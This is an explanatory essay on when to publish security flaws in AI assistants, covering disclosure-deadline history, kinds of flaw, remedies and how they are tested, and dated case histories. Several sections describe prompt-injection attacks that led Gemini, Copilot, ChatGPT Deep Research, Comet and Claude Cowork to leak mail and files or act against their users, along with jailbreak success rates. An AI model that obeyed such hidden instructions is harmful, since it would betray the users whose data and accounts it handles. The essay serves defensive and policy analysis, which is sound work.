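# When to Publish Security Flaws in Widely Used AI Assistants

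## What is a disclosure deadline, and what can go wrong in an AI assistant?

A disclosure deadline is a date on which the finder of a security flaw will publish the details, whether or not the company responsible has fixed it. The finder first reports the flaw privately, and the number of days between that report and publication is the disclosure window. For ordinary software, the usual window has been 90 days for about a decade. People who find flaws in AI assistants (chatbots, coding agents, AI browsers and other commercial products built around a language model) have largely adopted the same custom, though it suits some of their findings much better than others.

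Deadlines exist because silence and immediate publication both put users at risk. While a flaw stays secret, users do not know that they are exposed and take no precautions. Once the details are public, attackers can read them too. In *Full Disclosure*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2001) plots the danger against time. There is little danger while nobody knows of the flaw. The danger rises when somebody finds it, as word spreads and when someone announces it, then jumps by orders of magnitude when someone writes a tool that lets unskilled people use it. It falls when the vendor (the company that runs or sells the product) releases a patch, but never to zero, because many people do not install patches. Schneier calls the area under this curve the "window of exposure". People who favour secrecy hope to keep the curve low, while people who favour publication hope to make it short and accept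 a spike in danger.

Which side is right depends mostly on whether attackers would find the flaw anyway and whether the vendor would fix it without public pressure. In a January 2007 essay, Schneier argued that attackers would find it and that the vendor would not fix it unless pressed. On his argument, insecure software is largely an externality, because the harm falls on users and affects the vendor only through bad publicity.

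### From secrecy to the 90-day deadline

On 2 November 1988, a self-copying program called the Morris worm infected an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Twelve days later, according to Communications of the ACM, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) began at Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA (1988), the US defence research agency, announced that the team would help find and repair vulnerabilities as well as respond to emergencies. Its coordination centre, CERT/CC, became the clearinghouse for reports of security flaws. It checked the reports people sent, alerted the vendors, and published the flaws once a fix was available.

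That last condition removed any urgency. According to Schneier, many flaws stayed open for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to speak publicly. Frustration with this led to full disclosure, the practice of publishing a flaw immediately to everyone. Its main outlet was Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993. A 1999 defence of the practice in a magazine of the computing association USENIX pointed out that the internet was still working after six years, despite critics' predictions of chaos.

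CERT/CC then moved to a middle position. From October 2000 it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, though it could publish sooner if attacks were under way or later if the repair meant changing a technical standard. CERT/CC (2000) argued that a shorter limit would not help, because a large organisation would already find 45 days tough. It also said that without a responsible channel that eventually published, people who found flaws felt they had to go public themselves to make the vendor act. It would not distribute exploits, the working code that puts a flaw to use, because in its experience malicious use of such code harmed more people than the code helped. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training body, objected to the wait, telling Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", but conceded that CERT could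 hardly please both camps. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still uses the 45-day limit.

Most researchers in the 2000s practised what vendors called "responsible disclosure", which meant reporting a flaw privately, letting the vendor fix it, and then publishing. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (July 2010) complained that vendors were using the phrase to delay repairs indefinitely, sometimes for years, while attackers found the same flaws. It proposed an upper limit of 60 days for critical flaws in widely used software. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (July 2010) dropped the loaded word "responsible" but kept most of the practice. Under Microsoft's approach, the finder tells the vendor or a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and withholds the details until the vendor has had the chance to offer a tested fix. Only active attacks justify earlier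 disclosure. Microsoft's reason was that, in its ten years of experience, exploitation became much more likely once details were public.

Both companies wanted flaws reported privately first, but they disagreed about who should set the publication date. Schneier had already pointed out the problem with leaving that to the vendor, which is that a private report gets a company to act only as long as publication remains a credible threat. A fixed deadline sets a date for that publication.

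Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used products, Google's own included, made 90 days the norm. It started in 2014. For more than a decade before that, Project Zero (2019) recalls, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the date, and many fixes took over six months and some never came. The rule has changed several times since:

- In February 2015 Google (2015) added a grace period of up to 14 days for fixes that were nearly finished.
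- From January 2020 the team held details back for the full 90 days even if the fix came on day 20. Willis (2020) explained that a vendor who patched early would thereby gain time for users to install the patch.
- In April 2021 Willis (2021) set out "90+30", under which the details of a flaw that the vendor fixed on time came out 30 days after the fix.

Other teams copied the policy, including Facebook's in September 2020, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*. The team that started the 90-day norm is now phasing it out. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced a window of 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028.

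Vendors learned to meet the deadline. Of 1,927 reports that Project Zero counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. It is harder to tell how much of this the deadline caused. The team reports that one vendor became 40% faster over seven years, but there is no comparison group. It also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that carry no deadline, so part of the gain may reflect that priority rather than faster work overall.

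### What an assistant consists of

A user might connect an assistant to a mailbox and ask it when the dentist's appointment is. The application code, which is ordinary software on the vendor's servers, receives the question, adds the vendor's standing instructions and passes the text on. A classifier, a smaller AI system, checks the request and blocks it if it scores as harmful. The language model then outputs a line of text requesting a mailbox search. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so the application code passes the search to an email tool, which runs it with the permission the user granted when connecting the account. The messages it finds go back to the model as text, and the model writes an answer, which a classifier may also check before the user sees it.

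The model, the classifiers, the application code, and the connected tools and accounts can each fail in their own way. The assistant also has two weak points that older email programs did not have. First, the model receives the user's question and the text of the emails, whoever wrote them, in a single stream, and nothing reliably separates instructions from content. Second, the assistant works with the user's permissions, so anyone who can steer it can reach whatever the user can reach.

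### Four kinds of finding

*Ordinary software bugs* are mistakes in the application code or in the libraries it uses. A harmless example is a mix-up of account numbers that shows one user the subject line of a stranger's email about lunch. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) class these as infrastructure reports and cite catalogued bugs in NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, libraries that much AI software runs on. Existing disclosure rules handle these bugs well enough.

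*Prompt injection* means hidden instructions in a web page, email or file that make an assistant act against its user. For example, invisible text in a newsletter might make an assistant summarize the user's mail in rhyme. That is harmless, but the same weakness might let the sender of an email make the assistant forward private messages. The severity depends on which tools the assistant is connected to. Cattell and colleagues note that an attack may put little at risk in a basic chatbot, but more in an assistant with access to email or a calendar.

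A *jailbreak* is a way for a user to make a model give help that its safeguards are meant to block. A pupil who gets a homework assistant to swear has jailbroken it. The pupil has defeated a safeguard but hasn't broken into a system or exposed any data. The worry is that someone could use the same trick to get help with, say, a weapon.

*Leaks of training data or model internals* expose something the vendor meant to keep private. A model may recite a passage from its training text word for word, which is harmless if the passage is a nursery rhyme but can do harm if it includes someone's phone number. In 2023, researchers at Google and elsewhere found a way to make ChatGPT do this, told its vendor, OpenAI, and published after 90 days. Internals can also leak through ordinary queries. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025) describes model stealing, in which an outsider sends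 a model many queries and trains a copy on the answers. In an early case, an email filter from the security company Proofpoint revealed enough of its scores for outsiders to build an imitation.

The harm lands on different people in each case, and so does the ability to do anything about it.

| Finding | Who bears the harm | Who could act on a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug | Users whose data or accounts the bug exposes | Users, by disconnecting the mailbox; only the vendor can correct the code |
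| Prompt injection | The user, and people whose messages are in the mailbox | The user or an employer's IT staff, by cutting the assistant's access or requiring approval before it sends anything |
| Jailbreak | Third parties, if the help is dangerous; the vendor's reputation | Almost nobody except the vendor |
| Leak of training data | People whose details the model recites | Those people, a little: they can change a password but cannot withdraw the text |
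| Leak of model internals | The vendor | The vendor, by limiting queries or the detail in each answer |

### Why the kind of finding affects the timing

In 1994 a Bugtraq reader whose machine ran volunteer-made software, with no company behind it, explained the need for full disclosure by writing, "I am my own vendor". Without published details, this reader could neither tell whether the machine was vulnerable nor repair it. Users of an AI assistant can't repair it themselves because the model and the code are on the vendor's servers, so the most they can do is switch something off.

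Publishing a flaw before it is fixed is sometimes justified as a warning to users. In September 2010, Google clarified that its 60-day deadline marked the point at which users were better served by knowing enough to disable a service or restrict access to it, and was not a punishment for slow vendors. This reasoning fits prompt injection well, since "disconnect your mailbox for now" is useful advice that reveals very little about the technique. It hardly applies to jailbreaks, because the people whom a dangerous answer might hurt have probably never used the assistant and have no setting to change. Publishing an unfixed jailbreak can still put pressure on the vendor and help customers judge how far to trust the safeguards, but those are weaker reasons to publish early.

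Publishing an unfixed flaw can also help attackers more with AI assistants than with ordinary software. Project Zero argues that publishing the occasional unfixed software bug does attackers little good, because a typical report covers one step in a longer attack and anyone able to build the rest could have managed without it. It adds that attackers who do wait for public bugs prefer design flaws and logic errors, which need little further work. Many jailbreaks and prompt injections look more like these exceptions, because they are text and easily copied. Bieringer and colleagues observe that people can already collect such attacks from the internet. Before chatbots were widely used, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, judged attacks on machine learning to be brittle and more useful as warnings than as weapons. That was a fair description of doctored images in a laboratory, but it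 is a poor description of prompts that anyone can paste into a chat window.

A deadline also presupposes that the vendor can finish a repair in time. Vendors can correct application code, adjust a classifier or retrain a model, but these repairs differ greatly in how likely they are to succeed. Bieringer and colleagues point out that some weaknesses in AI may have no fix, and say that when to disclose these is an open question. They suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which would give the provider time to adapt its other defences. CSET instead concluded from partial patches that disclosures should put mitigations first and address users as well as vendors.

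Some of these findings are not "vulnerabilities" in the established sense. The CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities, covers only weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The stranger's subject line qualifies, but the swearing homework assistant probably does not, since no secret got out and the service kept running. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose the word "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope its makers have defined, and a process for reporting flaws called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. The vendor publishes a document stating what the whole system is for and what its known limits are, and people who report a behaviour use that document to argue that it is a flaw. For example, getting past a hate speech filter is a flaw if the document for the finished product says the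 filter blocks hate speech, but hateful output from a bare model is not a flaw if its document says the model can produce it.

One objection is that vendors would set the standard they are judged by, and could declare any problem they didn't want to fix out of scope. The proposal lets them exclude problems they don't intend to fix, or can't fix, within a year. But it also provides an independent panel to hear appeals, and a clause that brings a use into scope once it has become common, whatever the vendor originally intended.

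It is harder to tell when a flaw is gone. People expect a spam filter to miss an occasional message, so Cattell and colleagues would not count one missed email as a flaw, but they would value a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter. They also note that models lack distinct exploited and unexploited states. Suppose a jailbreak works in one attempt out of fifty, and the vendor's change reduces that to one in five hundred. The finder and the vendor can then disagree in good faith about whether the flaw is still open.

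## What does it take to fix a flaw in an assistant that millions are using?

A vendor has to reproduce a reported flaw before repairing it, which can take many attempts with an assistant. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal in one run and a forbidden answer in the next. In the earlier example of a jailbreak that works in one attempt out of fifty, an engineer who tries it 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it work, and could close the report in good faith. A 95% chance of seeing it work at least once requires about 150 attempts. Finders can help by reporting how often the attack worked, on which model version and with which tools connected, since any of these can change the result.

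### From the report to the deployed fix

Once engineers have reproduced the flaw, they judge how serious it is. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, ask whether a single bad answer can do serious damage or whether an attacker needs a long run of them. In the second case, the vendor may have time to repair the flaw before much harm is done. Vendors could equally well use the criteria by which Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, decided which of their jailbreak test results to publish. The criteria start from the worst realistic harm and cover its scale, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether attackers mainly lack information or physical materials.

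Finders seldom see how a vendor rates a flaw. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that laboratories assess reports by opaque internal methods and have an incentive to play them down. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, so the complaint reflects a finder's perspective, but the incentive is real.

The vendor then chooses a remedy and tests it. Testing the remedy is harder than reproducing the flaw. Suppose the change has cut the jailbreak's success rate from one in 50 to one in 500. The 150 attempts that were enough to reveal the original flaw would now all fail about three times in four, and the engineer might well conclude that the flaw was gone. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 500, the engineer needs about 1,500 attempts without a success. The vendor also has to run a large sample of ordinary requests to see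 whether the change has broken anything else.

Few people want to read thousands of answers, so testers usually have other AI models grade them, and those models make mistakes. Maple and colleagues checked their automated judges against 859 answers that people had labelled. The judges passed 16.4% of the harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. At those rates they would have flagged at least 37.9% of the answers in the benchmark itself, but they flagged fewer than 19%, so the error rate evidently depends on the kind of answer. A fix that changes the style of the answers may therefore also change how often the judges are wrong, which would make results from before and after the fix harder to compare.

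Deploying a fix is the easy part for most assistants. A change on the vendor's servers (a server-side fix) reaches every user at once. Coding agents and AI browsers that run partly on the user's machine may also require users to install an update. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, are harder still to fix because the developer cannot recall old copies. After deployment, the vendor watches for reworded versions of the attack, and if they work, it has to choose a remedy again.

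### Seven remedies

Suppose hidden text in a newsletter makes an email assistant forward private messages to a stranger. The vendor could respond in any of the ways below. The speeds are relative to each other.

| Remedy | Speed | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one string | Fastest | Almost nothing | Any rewording |
| Close the route by which data leaves | Fast, if the route is in application code | A convenience, such as images from outside sites | Other routes, and misleading answers |
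| Ask the user to confirm actions | Fairly fast | Interruptions | Approvals that users give without reading |
| Remove a tool | Fast | A feature that people use | Whatever the remaining tools can do |
| Retrain a classifier | Moderate | Legitimate requests that it blocks | Attacks unlike its training examples |
| Retrain the model | Slow | Computing, and retesting the whole assistant | Attacks unlike its training examples |
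| Redesign what untrusted text may trigger | Slowest | Engineering work and lost flexibility | Misleading answers |

Blocking the exact sentence hidden in the newsletter stops that newsletter but very few other attacks. The vendor can instead close the route through which the private messages escaped, although the hidden text may still steer the model. If the messages escaped through links to outside images, for example, the vendor can stop the assistant from loading such images, and nothing more leaves that way however the attacker words the newsletter. Removing the email-sending tool is just as reliable, but it takes away a feature that some customers bought the assistant for.

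Asking users to confirm an action leaves the decision to them, which is a good remedy if they read what they approve. However, some successful injections present the malicious step as a formality that the user's task requires, and a user in a hurry might well agree to it.

The most thorough remedy is to decide in application code which actions an email can trigger. If a user asks when a dentist's appointment is, then before the model reads any messages, the code can limit it to searching the mailbox and answering. If an email then makes the model try to send a message, the code blocks it. This is harder to do for requests like "deal with whatever my landlord is asking for", where the user wants the email to determine the action. Even in the dentist example, hidden text could make the assistant give the wrong date.

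### Fixing one example or the whole family

Any of these remedies can be too narrow. A vendor may stop only the attack in the report (an instance fix) or the method behind it (a class fix), and an instance fix can look complete because the reported attack no longer works. Ordinary software has the same problem. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models to patch six serious software vulnerabilities. The patches often closed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added checks that passed the tests without fixing the root cause. The experiment did not examine flaws in assistants, but it shows how a patch can pass its tests and still be only an instance fix.

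The best evidence that vendors can fix a whole class of jailbreaks quickly comes from Peng and colleagues in November 2024. They tested six jailbreak strategies on three language models, each with a classifier screening the requests. They gave the defence one successful example of each strategy, and another model wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests. They then retrained the classifier on these imitations and on harmless requests, and set its threshold aiming to refuse no more than before.

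The retrained classifier cut the success rate of fresh attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks using unseen variants of the strategies by a factor of more than 15. When the researchers retrained it on the original examples alone, both kinds of attack still succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but this result looks better than it should because the training included harmless requests from the same collection that the researchers used for the check.

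The experiment also shows why blocking strings is a poor substitute for retraining a classifier. In one rival defence, a model wrote text patterns to block. With one example of each original attack strategy, this defence reduced those attacks' success more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effect on unseen variants than the retrained classifier did.

The 240-fold figure calls for caution for two reasons. The method starts from an example, so somebody has to notice the jailbreak first, which is too late if one answer can do the damage. The variants were also fixed in advance, so nobody studied the new classifier and looked for a way around it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew the method might design attacks to exploit it.

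Two years later, well-known types of jailbreak still work on some widely available models. In 2026, Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems for MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests. They sent each system 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the rewritten ones. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for attacks that encode the request or directly override instructions.

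The low figures do not prove that the class fixes worked, even for three of the larger systems, which gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. A system could score low because it recognised the jailbreak or because it failed to understand the scrambled request. It may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests in the same form, such as a novelist's request for a villain's monologue.

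### What happens when attackers adapt

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a group that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences had originally been published with attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

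The attackers used four approaches. Some let a program search for better wordings or train an attacking model by trial and error, one used the target model's internal calculations, and the last was a competition with more than 500 human participants. The results cover several of the remedies above:

- *Instructions to the model.* One defence marks the trusted text, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Old, fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95% of the time.
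- *Retraining the model.* A model trained to resist prompt injection fell from a 2% attack success rate on fixed attacks to 96% on adaptive ones, which is to say that it offered almost no protection. Another, trained against jailbreaks, failed every time.
- *Filters.* Three of four classifiers let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth 71%.
- *Hidden checks.* One defence runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model asks for the same actions again, the untrusted text must be driving them. Attackers beat this in 76% of cases without knowing how it worked, and in 95% once they knew.

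On a subset of the tests that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people, as a group, succeeded on every test.

These results are compatible with the 240-fold reduction because the two experiments measured different things. Peng and colleagues tested known strategies and prepared variants, which is roughly what a vendor faces from people who copy a jailbreak off the internet. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker with plenty of computing power could break each defence, and did not measure how hard it was. When attacking filters, their program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a vendor should not reveal to an attacker. A retrained classifier can therefore be well worth deploying in the week after a jailbreak becomes public, even if someone who keeps trying can still get past it.

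None of the 12 defences used application code to limit what untrusted text may trigger, so the experiment did not test taking that decision away from the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for enforcing limits in code, though on a narrower problem. The researchers hid three secrets in a model's standing instructions and had an attacking program try to extract them through the chat, with ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds.

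Five defences that relied on a model's judgement all eventually failed. A screen on incoming messages failed in round 39, and the most durable defence, which placed security rules at both ends of the instructions, failed in round 277. Nearly all of the attack's progress came suddenly, after long stretches in which almost nothing leaked. In a 25-round trial, none of the five had leaked everything, so a vendor that stopped testing there could have mistakenly announced a fix.

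The only defence that never leaked was a simple piece of code that blocked any answer containing text from the instructions. It held through 15,000 attacks, on its own and combined with the other defences. But the researchers counted a secret as leaked only if it appeared word for word in the answer, which is also what the code checked, so a disguised secret could have passed the filter without being counted. Such code can also protect only text that the vendor can list beforehand, which rules out the private sentences in a user's mailbox.

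Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but one of their results is more favourable to layered defences. When they removed only the output filter from the full combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something. The highest severity score was 0.1, and a single secret would have scored 0.3, so none of the three secrets got out. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells this sort of testing and which the paper recommends, so such a firm conclusion calls for some caution.

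The companies' own researchers do not describe prompt injection as solved. Nasr and colleagues write that adding more filters does not fix the underlying problem, though they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers and hope that better testing will lead to reliable defences. MLCommons states that jailbreaks "cannot be completely prevented" but that their frequency and consequences can be reduced.

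If so, a vendor could sensibly report how much more an attack costs after a fix. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave leads, measures safeguards this way. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models to find how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A fix that multiplies this cost by a hundred is valuable even if the jailbreak remains possible.

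### What a filter costs everyone else

A stricter filter makes attacks harder, but it also blocks more legitimate requests. Suppose an assistant receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. The filter stops 99 attacks but also blocks about 10,000 legitimate requests, so fewer than one in a hundred of the requests it blocks is an attack.

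The filter blocks 10,000 legitimate requests and only 99 attacks because malicious requests are so rare. Catching the hundredth attack would hardly improve that ratio, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would spare about 9,000 legitimate requests. Whether 10,000 blocked requests are too many depends on what the attackers wanted. Most people would accept the inconvenience to stop someone from getting help with a biological weapon, but the filter does more harm than the jailbreak if the attackers only wanted a homework assistant to swear.

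The 99% figure also overstates how well the filter stops a persistent attacker, because it applies to each request separately. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The vendor can suspend accounts that trigger the filter repeatedly, but some of those may belong to legitimate users, such as chemistry teachers.

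Real filters face the same trade-off between catching attacks and blocking legitimate requests. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked like routine office instructions. A classifier could not have caught these without blocking many more genuine messages. Retraining on good examples can greatly improve the trade-off. Peng and colleagues stopped nearly all attacks of the known kinds while refusing slightly more harmless requests. Lowering the threshold is quicker, which matters to a vendor facing a publication date, but it catches more attacks only by blocking more legitimate requests. Adding another classifier, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5, could have the same effect.

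### Can a vendor patch a test result?

Researchers also report findings that don't describe a particular attack, such as "this model gives unsafe answers to a third of role-play attacks", and these leave the vendor with no single faulty line to correct. Maple and colleagues argue that the usual disclosure process fits such findings badly, because a benchmark publicly compares systems and does not report a single defect.

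A vendor that receives the exact test questions might train its model on them and earn a better score without making the model any safer against other attacks. MLCommons therefore does not publish the exact prompts, and says developers should be told the general failure mechanism and the safety property that failed. Authorised reviewers can inspect the full evidence under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues add that nobody can centrally patch open-weight models, so a published weakness may remain exploitable for as long as people run the old copies.

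This argument holds for blocking strings, which would improve a vendor's score without improving anything else. It is weaker for retraining a classifier, because Peng and colleagues needed only one example of each strategy to stop most unseen variants as well. A vendor that receives a few examples can use them to fix the whole class of flaw, provided that somebody else keeps a separate set of attacks to check the result. The case is therefore stronger for holding back some of the test material than for holding back all of it.

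The argument hardly applies to fixes in application code. MLCommons tested models with single text requests and left out assistants with tools. If an email can make an assistant forward private messages, the vendor can remove the sending tool or block that action, and the finder can check that it has done so. The point about central patching is also weaker for commercial assistants than for the eight systems in the benchmark, which were all open-weight. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can change it for every user, even if the change only partly fixes the flaw.

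The fix a finder can reasonably demand by a given date depends on the flaw. If an assistant sends mail on instructions in a newsletter, the vendor can commit to stopping that within 90 days, or much sooner. But it cannot sensibly commit to making role-play jailbreaks impossible by then. At most, it could offer a lower success rate for attacks it has not seen and report how many legitimate requests it blocked to achieve that.

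## How long have vendors taken to fix reported flaws?

For six prompt injections in commercial assistants, the available dates are good enough to calculate how many days passed between the private report and the vendor's deployed fix. The fastest fix took 15 days and the slowest about five months. These figures depend heavily on what counts as a fix. In one of the six cases, the finders published believing the vendor had fixed the flaw, then tested again and found that it hadn't.

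### The calendar invitations that steered Gemini

Google's Gemini assistant can read a user's email and calendar, open apps on a phone and control appliances at home. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that a stranger could misuse these abilities by sending the user an email or calendar invitation containing instructions. When the user later asked about the day's meetings, Gemini read the instructions and followed them. The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks on their own accounts. Gemini leaked emails and deleted calendar events in some, and opened the windows of a flat or streamed video of the user in others.

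The researchers reported the attacks on 22 February 2025 through Google's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. They also directly asked several Google employees to escalate the report. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy mitigations, and the researchers agreed. The two sides met by video on 6 March, 12 days after the report.

The 90 days Google had asked for ended on 23 May. On 26 June, day 124, Google asked the researchers to include in their paper a statement listing three defences it had deployed to all users: more confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. The statement did not give individual deployment dates, so 124 days is an upper limit on how long the fixes took. Google may have finished within the 90 days or up to about a month late.

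It is also unclear how much these defences fixed, because classifiers have done badly against attackers who adapt. Nassi and colleagues had rated 73% of the threats as high to critical. They estimated that the mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Their method scores likelihood and harm on a scale adapted from a car-security standard, which is less informative than testing the defences with new attacks would be. Google said it had validated the defences through extensive internal testing. It also described the attacks as "theoretical", although it had received video of them.

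### EchoLeak and the fix that needed a second attempt

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. In January 2025, Aim Security, an AI security startup, found that an email could make Copilot leak private files and messages without the recipient clicking on anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes what happened next, based mostly on an interview with Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss.

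Microsoft took the report seriously from the start. According to Gruss, its security team called the finding "super groundbreaking". Microsoft still took five months to deal with the flaw, which Gruss thought was very long for something of this kind. The delay was partly because the flaw was so new that it took time to find the right teams inside Microsoft and explain the problem and possible remedies to them.

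Microsoft spent the rest of the time engineering a fix. It attempted one in April, but further security issues around the flaw emerged in May. Aim waited for Microsoft to finish before publishing its research on 11 June. Microsoft told Goldman that it had updated its products, that customers did not have to do anything, and that the flaw had not affected any of them.

If Aim reported the flaw in January, Microsoft's attempted fix in April came 60 to 119 days later, so Microsoft could have met a strict 90-day deadline with a fix that failed. EchoLeak was a chain of several weaknesses, and Microsoft had already tried to block such attacks at several points along it. A vendor can stop a reported chain by breaking any one link, but an attacker may be able to replace that link. The April change could therefore have looked sufficient until someone examined the rest of the chain.

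### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT that gathers material from the web and from accounts the user has connected. The security company Radware found that a single email could make it send personal details from the user's mailbox to an outside server. The data went out from OpenAI's servers, so neither the user nor an employer's IT department could have seen this happen.

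Radware reported the flaw described in its *ShadowLeak* on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, which handles bug reports for vendors. Bugcrowd passed the report to OpenAI a day later. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware (2025) announced its findings on 18 September, 92 days after reporting the flaw.

The fix took 44 to 53 days, if "early August" means the first ten days of the month. Based only on OpenAI's messages, the figure would be 77 days. Radware praised OpenAI's collaboration in its press release, but the entry for the fix in Radware's timeline reads "No communication to us."

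Radware confirmed that the attack had stopped working, but told SecurityWeek that it believed a fairly large threat surface remained. On 26 September, 23 days after OpenAI had marked ShadowLeak as resolved, Radware reported a group of attacks it called ZombieAgent. OpenAI had defended against the earlier kind of leak by preventing ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses. Radware found a way to get data out without breaking that rule, and a way to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory so that the leak continued in later conversations.

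Bugcrowd reproduced the new attack within four days and forwarded it to OpenAI on 30 September. Four weeks later Radware asked for an update, and Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after Radware reported it to Bugcrowd. Radware (2026) published its findings on 8 January.

One could count this as two fixes that took roughly 50 and 81 days, or say that OpenAI took 181 days, from June to December, to stop an email from making ChatGPT leak a mailbox in this way. Counting two fixes is fairer to OpenAI's engineers, who stopped the attack first reported to them, so that an attacker in the autumn needed a new trick. But the 181 days better reflect how long people who had connected a mailbox to ChatGPT were at risk.

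### Comet's two-day fix

Comet is an AI browser made by Perplexity. Brave, which makes a competing browser with its own assistant, discovered that text on a web page could take control of Comet when the user asked for a summary of the page. Even a stranger's comment on a social media site could do this. In Brave's demonstration, the attacker gained access to the user's Perplexity account.

On 25 July 2025, Brave found a flaw and reported it to Perplexity, according to Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*. Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and deployed a first fix two days later, the quickest response in any of these cases. But Brave tested the fix the next day, found it incomplete and sent more details. On 11 August, Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication. Its final tests on 13 August suggested that the patch was working, and Brave published on 20 August.

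Brave then tested Comet again, found that Perplexity still had not fully blocked this kind of attack, and reported the flaw a second time. Although Brave had waited for a fix and checked it twice, Comet was still partly vulnerable to the attack when Brave published a description of it. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that on 1 October Brave found that barely visible text in screenshots could also steer Comet. Brave sent Perplexity a disclosure notice the next day.

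It was easier to check whether ShadowLeak had been fixed, because Radware had refined the attack until it worked every time. Even a few failures would have been good evidence that something had changed.

### Later cases

Some delays have little to do with how hard a flaw is to fix. Notion AI, the assistant in a widely used note-taking product, could leak a document's contents before the user had approved the assistant's edit. According to a timeline from Breached.company, a security site, the security firm PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 and resubmitted the report in a different format the same day at Notion's request. Notion closed the report as "Not Applicable" on 29 December. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026, and Notion acknowledged the flaw and deployed a fix the next day.

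Notion has the shortest fix time of the six, 15 days, even though it initially rejected the report. It fixed the flaw a day after accepting it. The report was sent on Christmas Eve, so staffing may have contributed to the rejection.

According to Breached.company, the researcher Johann Rehberger told Anthropic on 25 October 2025 that an attacker could use its file-upload service to get data out of Claude. Anthropic acknowledged the flaw but did not fix it. On 13 January 2026, 80 days after the report, it launched Claude Cowork, an assistant that works with the files on a user's computer, with the same flaw. Two days later, PromptArmor showed that files could be stolen from Cowork. Anthropic advised users not to give the assistant access to sensitive files, a sensible precaution but hard to follow because the product is meant to organise files.

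Coding agents add another difficulty because some run on the user's machine or in the customer's own automated workflows. In August 2026, researchers at the Black Hat security conference showed how outsiders could attack Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in the vendors' own GitHub repositories. In Anthropic's case, a prompt injection led to the theft of access credentials. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* notes that Anthropic issued several patches during the disclosure process before it assigned the flaw a CVE number, and any of those patches could count as the fix. Customers who use similar default settings may have the same weakness in their own workflows, and a repair to Anthropic's repository would not fix it there.

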